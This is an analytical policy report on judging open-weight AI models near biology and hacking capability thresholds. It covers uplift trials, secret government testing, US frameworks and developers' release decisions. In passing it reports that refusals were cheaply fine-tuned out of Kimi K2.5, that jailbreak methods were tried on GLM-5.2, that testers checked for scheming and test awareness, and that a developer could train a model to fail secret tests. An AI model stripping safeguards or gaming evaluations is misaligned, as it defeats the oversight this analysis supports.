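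Such a test shows whether a model can give good advice about a well-described problem. As Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, experts write the questions in technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The questions also leave out obtaining materials and handling equipment. For these reasons a high score probably overstates how much a model would help a novice. But most tests put each question to the model only once, which has the opposite effect, because a person can spend hours with several models and check one against another.

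### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

In 2026, researchers from nine institutions, including Brown University, Imperial College London and Anthropic's fellowship programme, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They found that it had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials, according to a summary in an automated newsletter, *Kimi K2.5*. A tester then cut the model's safety refusals from 100% to 5% with about ten hours' work and less than $500 of computing, and the model kept its core abilities. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its link to the study is a possible conflict of interest, but the low cost is consistent with what RAND found when it removed refusals from other open-weight models.

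SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The hacking comparison is rough because Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, and The Next Web reports that it refused no biology tasks either. That can't be true of biology questions in general, because CAISI found that the model held back on some.

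In its biology test, CAISI asked each model a private set of sensitive questions and graded how fully the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than other Chinese models. Published methods of getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed.

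A model that answered every question confidently but wrongly would look dangerous on this test, although it would waste the time of anyone trying to misuse it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers may deter people better than refusals do, because a refusal prompts them to look elsewhere. CAISI's result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 was more likely to answer than American models, but not whether its answers were useful. For an open-weight model, the usefulness of the answers matters more, because anyone with the weights can modify the model so that it answers.

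### Over the line without an announcement

OpenAI treats the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology, like its other recent models, and deploys it with matching safeguards. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 by CAISI's measure, and the independent evaluation put Kimi K2.5 at a similar level. If OpenAI's caution is justified, these two open-weight models may also be over the High threshold.

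The timing supports the same conclusion. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Even if open-weight models lagged by a full year, longer than any estimate in the previous section, they would have reached that model's level by May 2026, unless the lag is longer in biology.

GLM-5.2 could still be below the threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on biological knowledge but not at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and GLM-5.2 might have the same weakness compared with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.2 is also partly a precaution, so matching that model doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is dangerous. But to place GLM-5.2 below the threshold, someone would need to name a relevant test on which it does clearly worse than the closed models that developers treat as above the threshold. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, offered no such test. The Next Web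 reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, so the company had no stated threshold to report on.

### Novices on paper

A question set tests the model by itself. To measure uplift, researchers give people a task, let only some use AI, and compare the results. Early trials often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's trials still found notable uplift in work related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.

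Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran a larger trial with biology novices in 2025. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Those working with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some tasks lasted up to 13 hours.

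With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself a little more than tripled. These are some of the separate scores, in percentages:

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
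| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. On most of the tests, the best model also scored higher by itself than novices did with AI. On molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. A novice could have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, so this trial is closer to another test of the models than it first appears.

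AI gave participants an advantage on every task except the long design task. For that task, the organisers had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that part of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right source. However, the organisers accidentally left out a section of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which may also help explain the result.

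Nearly 90% of the participants who had AI indicated no difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but this measure can't support that conclusion. Participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention, and the questions were harmless stand-ins, so the safeguards had little to block.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects, so many fit OpenAI's definition of a novice well.

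The participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for misuse. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

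The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Five of the 76 without AI managed it, and four of the 77 with AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more, and so had the experts and experienced forecasters they consulted:

| Completed the central tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
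| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes, the result in the last row is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would be without AI to AI raising it to 2.6 times that level, so it doesn't prove that AI is useless to novices. The forecasters expected AI to slightly more than double the rate, and the trial can't exclude that. It does show that they greatly overestimated how many beginners would finish. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial would need roughly 350 to 400 people in each group, about five times as many as this one had.

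Other results favour AI slightly. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but AI most likely gave a modest benefit.

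The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

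A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one project. But they also barred participants from studying the subject outside the sessions or asking other people for help, and they ended the trial after eight weeks. A determined person would face none of these limits. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

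A ten-person laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025 also found no significant difference, but a trial that small could only have detected a very large one.

### Which result counts for more

AI was much more useful on written tasks than in the laboratory because of what the tasks required. Differences between models don't explain the gap, since both of the larger trials came out in February 2026 and relied on many of the same models. A novice doing a written task could pass the model's answer straight to the examiner, but a novice in the laboratory had to carry it out, and one who could not recognise a bad answer might find out only when the experiment failed.

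The laboratory trial bears more directly on a threshold such as OpenAI's, because it measured what novices could do. Its comparison group, which used the internet without AI, is a fair approximation of OpenAI's 2021 baseline. A large effect would have been strong evidence that the models exceeded the threshold, but the actual result is only weak evidence that they fell below it. "Cannot rule it out" remained a reasonable description of Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants used.

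Trials are also slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published, Opus 4 was nine months old. Participants had received access to GPT-5 only in the seventh week, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Two months after publication, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could download, matched GPT-5 in CAISI's general tests. The trial is therefore better evidence of what open-weight models could do for a novice in the spring of 2026 than of what the closed models of that time could do.

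This delay matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, which their developers may have replaced by the time a trial's results appear. An open-weight model stays in circulation, so a result that arrives a year late still applies to it, and researchers can run exactly the same version years later. Governments can use a late result to judge how urgently to prepare, although it comes too late to undo the release.

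Question sets remain the only practical way to judge a new model in the weeks before its weights are released. They are most useful when a model scores low, because a model that lacks knowledge of virology can't provide it. High scores are harder to interpret, and trials can help by measuring how much models with known scores actually assisted people. A developer whose model scores far above the models of mid-2025 can't rely on the laboratory result and should want a new trial before publishing the weights.

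Both trials also leave out people with training, who are better able to notice a model's mistakes. For its 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran a written planning exercise with 33 participants. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average when they planned a catastrophic scenario with a model's help, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. It is unknown whether trained people would gain as much in a laboratory, but they may reach a dangerous level before novices do.

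### Genome and protein models

Some open models work with DNA or proteins and don't give written advice. Genome models learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text, and can evaluate or propose new sequences. Protein models predict a protein's shape or design new proteins. Researchers use both kinds to develop medicines and study disease, and academic groups routinely publish the weights so that others can check and extend the work. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published the weights, code and training data of its genome model Evo 2. It had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

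None of the tests above covers these specialised biological models. The models don't teach a beginner anything, and a user has to know what to ask for and then make the result in a laboratory. Their main danger is that they could help skilled people alter a known agent or design a new one. OpenAI's High threshold in biology excludes new agents, so a specialised model could be dangerous without coming near it.

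In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that ranks specialised biological AI tools by their potential for misuse. Just under a quarter of the leading tools fell into the highest-risk group, and about three-fifths of that group were fully open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Publication has been normal for specialised biological tools, including many in the index's highest-risk group, whereas developers of the riskiest language models at least argue about whether to publish the weights.

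Language models may also make these tools easier to use. In one programming task in Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI scored 77.8%, and those without it scored 16.7%. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology, which makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences, the kind of work in which general models gave their participants poor help. A general open-weight model that scores below a threshold by itself could therefore give much more help when connected to specialised tools, and its developer would have to test the combination to find out.

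## Confidential testing and private warnings

A tester who finds that an open-weight model is close to a dangerous threshold can privately warn a government agency, another company or the engineers who would have to repair the damage, and tell the public later or not at all. Governments and companies have set up several channels for such warnings, mostly with closed models in mind.

| Channel | Who learns of the finding | When | Does it cover open-weight developers? |
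|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The tester and anyone the tester tells | Before release with the developer's help, otherwise after | Yes, and after release nobody needs their consent |
| Reviewer under a nondisclosure agreement | The reviewer and the developer | Usually before release | Only if they hire one |
| California's SB 53 | A state emergency office, and the public in part | Every three months, and on release | Yes, for the largest models |
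| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | By the day the model reaches the European market | Yes, for large models |
| Exchange between companies | Other members of an industry body | Whenever a member chooses | Some American ones |
| US voluntary framework | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Up to 30 days before vetted partners get the model | No |
| US clearinghouse for software flaws | People who can repair the flaws | After someone finds a flaw | It handles flaws, whichever model found them |

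### Private tests and outside reviewers

Developers can't train a model on the answers to a test they have never seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. (CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially harmful. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a broader project that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

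Scale published its overall results, but an agency could test downloaded weights privately and tell nobody, not even the developer. But outsiders couldn't check the questions in such a test. OpenAI repaired its ProtocolQA test after METR asked for further checks, whereas a bad question in a secret test could go unnoticed for years.

Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes, but a nondisclosure agreement limits whom they can warn. METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about gpt-oss, and OpenAI never revealed its cut-offs for a High rating. A better agreement would require the developer to show reviewers the cut-offs in advance, as METR suggested, and would allow reviewers to take an unresolved disagreement to a named government office. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for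 an audit but withhold instructions that would help people misuse the model.

### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If the developer of such a model has over $500 million in yearly revenue, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

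The summaries look like the right channel for a near-threshold finding, but they cover only risks from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer describes the risk of misuse by other people in a separate report, which it publishes by the day of release and may edit to remove details that would endanger public safety. If the weights are open, the state may therefore learn about that risk only on release day, when it can no longer prevent it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but a worrying test score does not in itself count as an incident.

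The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also send the AI Office a confidential report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. The public gets a summary at most. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

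The early EU notice reveals little because it covers the amount of computing, not what the model can do. The more informative report can arrive as late as release day. It is also unclear what an office should do if a report shows dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Zhang found that governments recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards but had no clear procedure for escalating a case to that restriction.

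### Warnings between companies and coordinated disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members have included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies have good reason to warn each other about a trick that gets past everyone's safeguards, but much less reason to tell competitors that an unreleased model is unexpectedly strong. The Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models are not members, so the Forum is a poor way to warn them or hear from them.

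Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. Someone who discovers a flaw privately tells the software's maker, allows a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a version for AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Developers and testers would report dangerous abilities to a coordinator, who would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to prepare for those abilities.

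The analogy with software vulnerability disclosure works well before a model's release, when the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back, but badly once the weights are public. A 90-day disclosure deadline then makes sense only if defenders can do something useful in that time, such as fix the programs that the model can attack.

The United States already has a channel for such warnings. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse, launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and distributes repairs. If testers discover that an open-weight model can break into a browser, they can in principle report the flaws it used without naming the model. This protects people against the flaws the testers found, but not against others the model finds later. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly told the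 US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before announcing that they had found any, and withheld the names of the algorithms and their methods.

CSIS proposes comparable clearinghouses for biology and nuclear security. In biology, a coordinator could warn companies that make DNA to order, or the people who manage vaccine stockpiles. But there is no quick fix to distribute, and existing processes are slow. CSIS notes that the US government still hadn't finished an update, due in August 2025, to its framework for screening DNA orders.

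### The order of June 2026

The United States has the most developed system of confidential testing. Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after rejecting an earlier draft. It gave several agencies 60 days to create two things.

A classified set of tests measures the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered, give the government confidential access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who will receive it early.

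Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't mention open weights, and its tests don't cover biology, so a developer with a worrying virology result would have to take it elsewhere.

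### The framework of August 2026

White House officials discussed the finished framework with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI on 4 August. The White House did not publish it, so nearly everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Those people agreed that open-weight models were exempt, but the reports differ on which countries' models the exemption covers. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters story published by CNA, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) make no distinction by country. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describe an exemption for open models made by American companies.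 *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times, emphasises Chinese models.

These accounts probably all describe the same rule. Ramkumar's sources said only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go through the tests, which leaves out open-weight models from every country. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing the American press, added that initially exempt open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump.

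Ramkumar also reported that companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly qualify, while Meta and SpaceX might not. If the phrase means "among the best available", it would exclude most open-weight models even without an exemption, because they trail the best closed models by months. The standard would rise with each stronger closed model, so an open-weight model could be as dangerous as the models that prompted the order and still not qualify.

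The exemption is partly reasonable. A voluntary American scheme has little influence over DeepSeek or Moonshot, so including open weights would mainly have delayed American releases when the administration wanted American alternatives to cheap Chinese models. Agencies can also test open-weight models without permission once the weights are published. But only a test before release can change the decision to publish, so the 30 days would be most valuable for the open-weight models that the framework exempts. For comparison, the British and American agencies had one week with the hosted version of Kimi K3 before they published their findings.

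### What has changed since August

As of 10 September, the framework was still confidential, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted Astra for testing.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework and related records. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the tests were classified but the framework was not. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended keeping the framework private, saying the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified.

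On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. One of the three legal grounds for withholding this document was the exemption for classified information, which suggests the government now considers at least part of the framework classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

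This secrecy also affects US allies. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. Open-weight models are the only ones that UK AISI can always test after release.

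On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord names biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the accord has no legal force and that companies don't have to publish their audits.

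At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board committees aim to finish reviewing compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord goes further than the August framework on open weights in one respect. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed it, so an auditor could ask how Nvidia tests a model before release. The framework does not provide for this. But the auditor would report to the company's board, and no Chinese developer signed. Monitoring models in use is also impossible once people have downloaded them.

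The White House had not announced an end to the exemption by early December. On 24 November an official restated the administration's strong support for open-weight models, even while it considered tougher action against Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

### Judging an unreleased model from outside

When a developer shares nothing, outsiders can still estimate roughly how strong its next model will be. One clue is how much computing the training took:

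operations = number of chips × seconds of training × useful operations per chip per second.

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. It is not public how many of them worked on any one model, for how long, or of which type. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, and the newer Blackwell chips more than twice that. Here are three sets of assumptions, all invented apart from the 20,000 chips:

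| Chips used | Days of training | Operations per chip per second | Total operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 4 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 90 | 4 × 10^14 | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 90 | 9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest. The type of chip alone can determine whether the model crosses California's threshold. That type is in dispute because the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell chips illegally.

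A technical report often allows a better estimate of training compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 60 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. Training on the answers of other companies' models, as Kratsios alleged Moonshot did, would make a model stronger than that amount suggests. A developer that filters out virology papers may produce a large model that knows little virology. Technical reports sometimes mention such choices, but the reports are often published at the same time as the weights, and developers choose which scores to include.

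A model's size matters because it determines who can run it. Before the weights are released, the price and speed of a hosted version give a rough idea of the model's size, since larger models usually cost more and respond more slowly. Price can mislead, though, because a company can sell access at a loss. The hosted version is much more useful for testing the model directly, provided the developer's filters don't block the tests.

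A developer's earlier models can be a very poor guide to what its next model will be able to do. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never gained full code execution on ExploitBench, but two months later its successor nearly matched Mythos Preview on that benchmark. Anyone who had expected a modest improvement would have been underprepared.

Clues like these can justify asking a developer for access or warning defenders to expect the release of a strong model, but they can't show whether a model is above or below a capability threshold.

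### Is the secrecy worth it?

The best argument for secrecy is that a public warning tells misusers which model is dangerous, which helps the less skilled most because they can't compare models themselves. If the government tells only the people who can act on the warning, defenders get a head start. Secrecy also protects the tests, since a developer who knew the NSA's questions could train a model to fail them.

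But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. Their staff can already handle classified work, and their contracts bar them from taking money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would take extra time and money, but that seems worthwhile because the tests would stay secret.

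Unpublished rules also make it hard to tell whether officials are being cautious or playing favourites. Protect Democracy worries that officials could speed up reviews for companies the White House likes. Five Democratic senators complained in August that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models made Chinese ones look more predictable. Under the accord, companies set their own controls and choose their own auditors, and unless results are published, outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

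Withholding a test result can also reveal it. Suppose that a government tests 100 open-weight models and 10 are near a threshold. If it publishes reassuring results for the other 90, anyone can identify the 10 from the missing reports. If it also withholds half of the reassuring results at random, 55 models have no report, and only 18% of those are near the threshold. But the public then loses 45 results that the government could safely have published. Under the American rule, nobody has to disclose taking part, so the absence of a statement similarly reveals little. Delaying a release can reveal just as much as withholding a result. Z.ai showed potential misusers which model to wait for when it delayed GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability.

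Once a model's weights are public, the value of keeping test results secret depends on how hard the tests are to repeat. For hacking, that value disappears quickly. ExploitBench was available to Z.ai and Anthropic as well as to governments, and anyone who can run a model can try it on some software. A government that keeps quiet about a released model's hacking ability for more than a few weeks is mostly keeping the information from defenders. It would do better to name the model publicly once the most urgent fixes have been released.

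Biology tests are harder to repeat, because the best question sets are private and trials with people take months. Someone who downloads a model can't easily tell whether its virology advice is good, so a private finding may stay useful for a year or more. A mistaken finding would also go uncorrected for longer, since nobody else is likely to have run the same test. So outside review of secret results is most important in biology, which the June order's tests don't cover.

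## Release decisions on models close to a threshold

The developer of an open-weight model nearly always makes the final decision on its release, so a private warning can prevent release only if the developer acts on it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no shared standard guides that decision. Developers' past decisions are therefore the best evidence of how they handle unclear results.

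### GPT-2 and gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually convincing text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI had no capability threshold to apply and no good way to measure the danger, so it published only a version with 124 million weights and explained why. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August. In November OpenAI published the full model and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

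This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, so each step released a stronger model. Seeing little misuse after the early steps was only modest evidence about the full model, because a model may be of little use to misusers until it reaches a certain ability. Other people's work also limited how long the delay could matter. In August, two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

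By 2025 OpenAI had thresholds and much better tests. On 12 July it postponed the release of its open-weight model indefinitely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, after testing it with malicious fine-tuning and concluding that it was below its High capability threshold. OpenAI published the scores and an outline of the method, but not the cut-offs for a High rating.

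Rival models released during the testing made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance, but they did not make it any safer. Özcan and colleagues call comparison with rival models a moving target, and object that OpenAI decided without external oversight. They are right about the decision, since METR and the other reviewers had no say in the release, but too harsh about the evidence, because those reviewers improved the tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI attracted more criticism than they did, partly because it had published its tests.

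### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is one of the fullest public accounts of a release decision. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly considered whether publishing them would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. It compared more than the models' abilities, because a model no stronger than its rivals could still be more dangerous if it were easier to use or adapt, or if it could work with images and sound.

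Its own staff ran three sets of tests:

- Tests on weapons and hacking measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.
- Tests of general misuse used direct requests for harmful content, as well as tasks in which the models could operate tools.
- Tests in 17 languages paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, using text, images and audio. The pairs show whether a model can tell the difference or simply refuses anything that looks suspicious.

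Both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide and children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

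Of the four results, only FAR.AI's bears directly on a threshold for misuse, but Thinking Machines reports them together. It says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Readers can't tell which of these findings came from FAR.AI, which matters because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

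The company also fine-tuned helpful-only versions of both models and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the only training it describes is training the models to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI had also trained copies of gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling study therefore shows what a person gets by removing the refusals, but is weaker evidence of what capabilities a skilled group could add.

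Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That is believable for a model well behind the best, although the company's account includes no scores and does not name the comparison models. People could already download GLM-5.2, which may be over OpenAI's High threshold in biology. A model that only matched it would therefore add little risk, but might still be over the threshold.

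### Stages from hosted access to open weights

For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes staging the release by access, so that more people can use the same model in more ways at each step:

| Type of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access | Vetted defenders | Finding and repairing weaknesses before the public gets the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
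| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and what a retrained model can do |
| Monitored hosted access | The public | Seeing how people misuse the model while the company can still step in |
| Open weights | Anyone | Unrestricted use, study and alteration |

With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data and control the training method, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Thinking Machines admits that this allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, though it can still monitor what customers do, keep its safeguards running and cut customers off. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its product Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this approach.

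The stages don't have to end in open weights. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might later publish a model it had held back if defences had improved. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model soon goes out of date.

The company says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should trigger a pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. These are the answers a developer with a near-threshold model would most need. So far the scheme lists the options but gives no rule for choosing between them, though the company plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

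Monitored access also reveals little about the most dangerous people, because someone who plans serious misuse and knows that the weights will be released has every reason to behave well on the hosted service and wait. A few months without incident would show mainly that casual users weren't causing much harm.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted model for 11 days in July 2026 before publishing the weights. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), explained that the delay was to allow time to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers. The post warned that the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf but reported no tests for misuse.

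Moonshot released K3 on schedule (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), although NIST had published the British and American assessment of the model's hacking ability four days earlier. The company could reasonably have found the assessment reassuring, because K3 was far behind the best American models. But K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which people could already download, so its release added risk.

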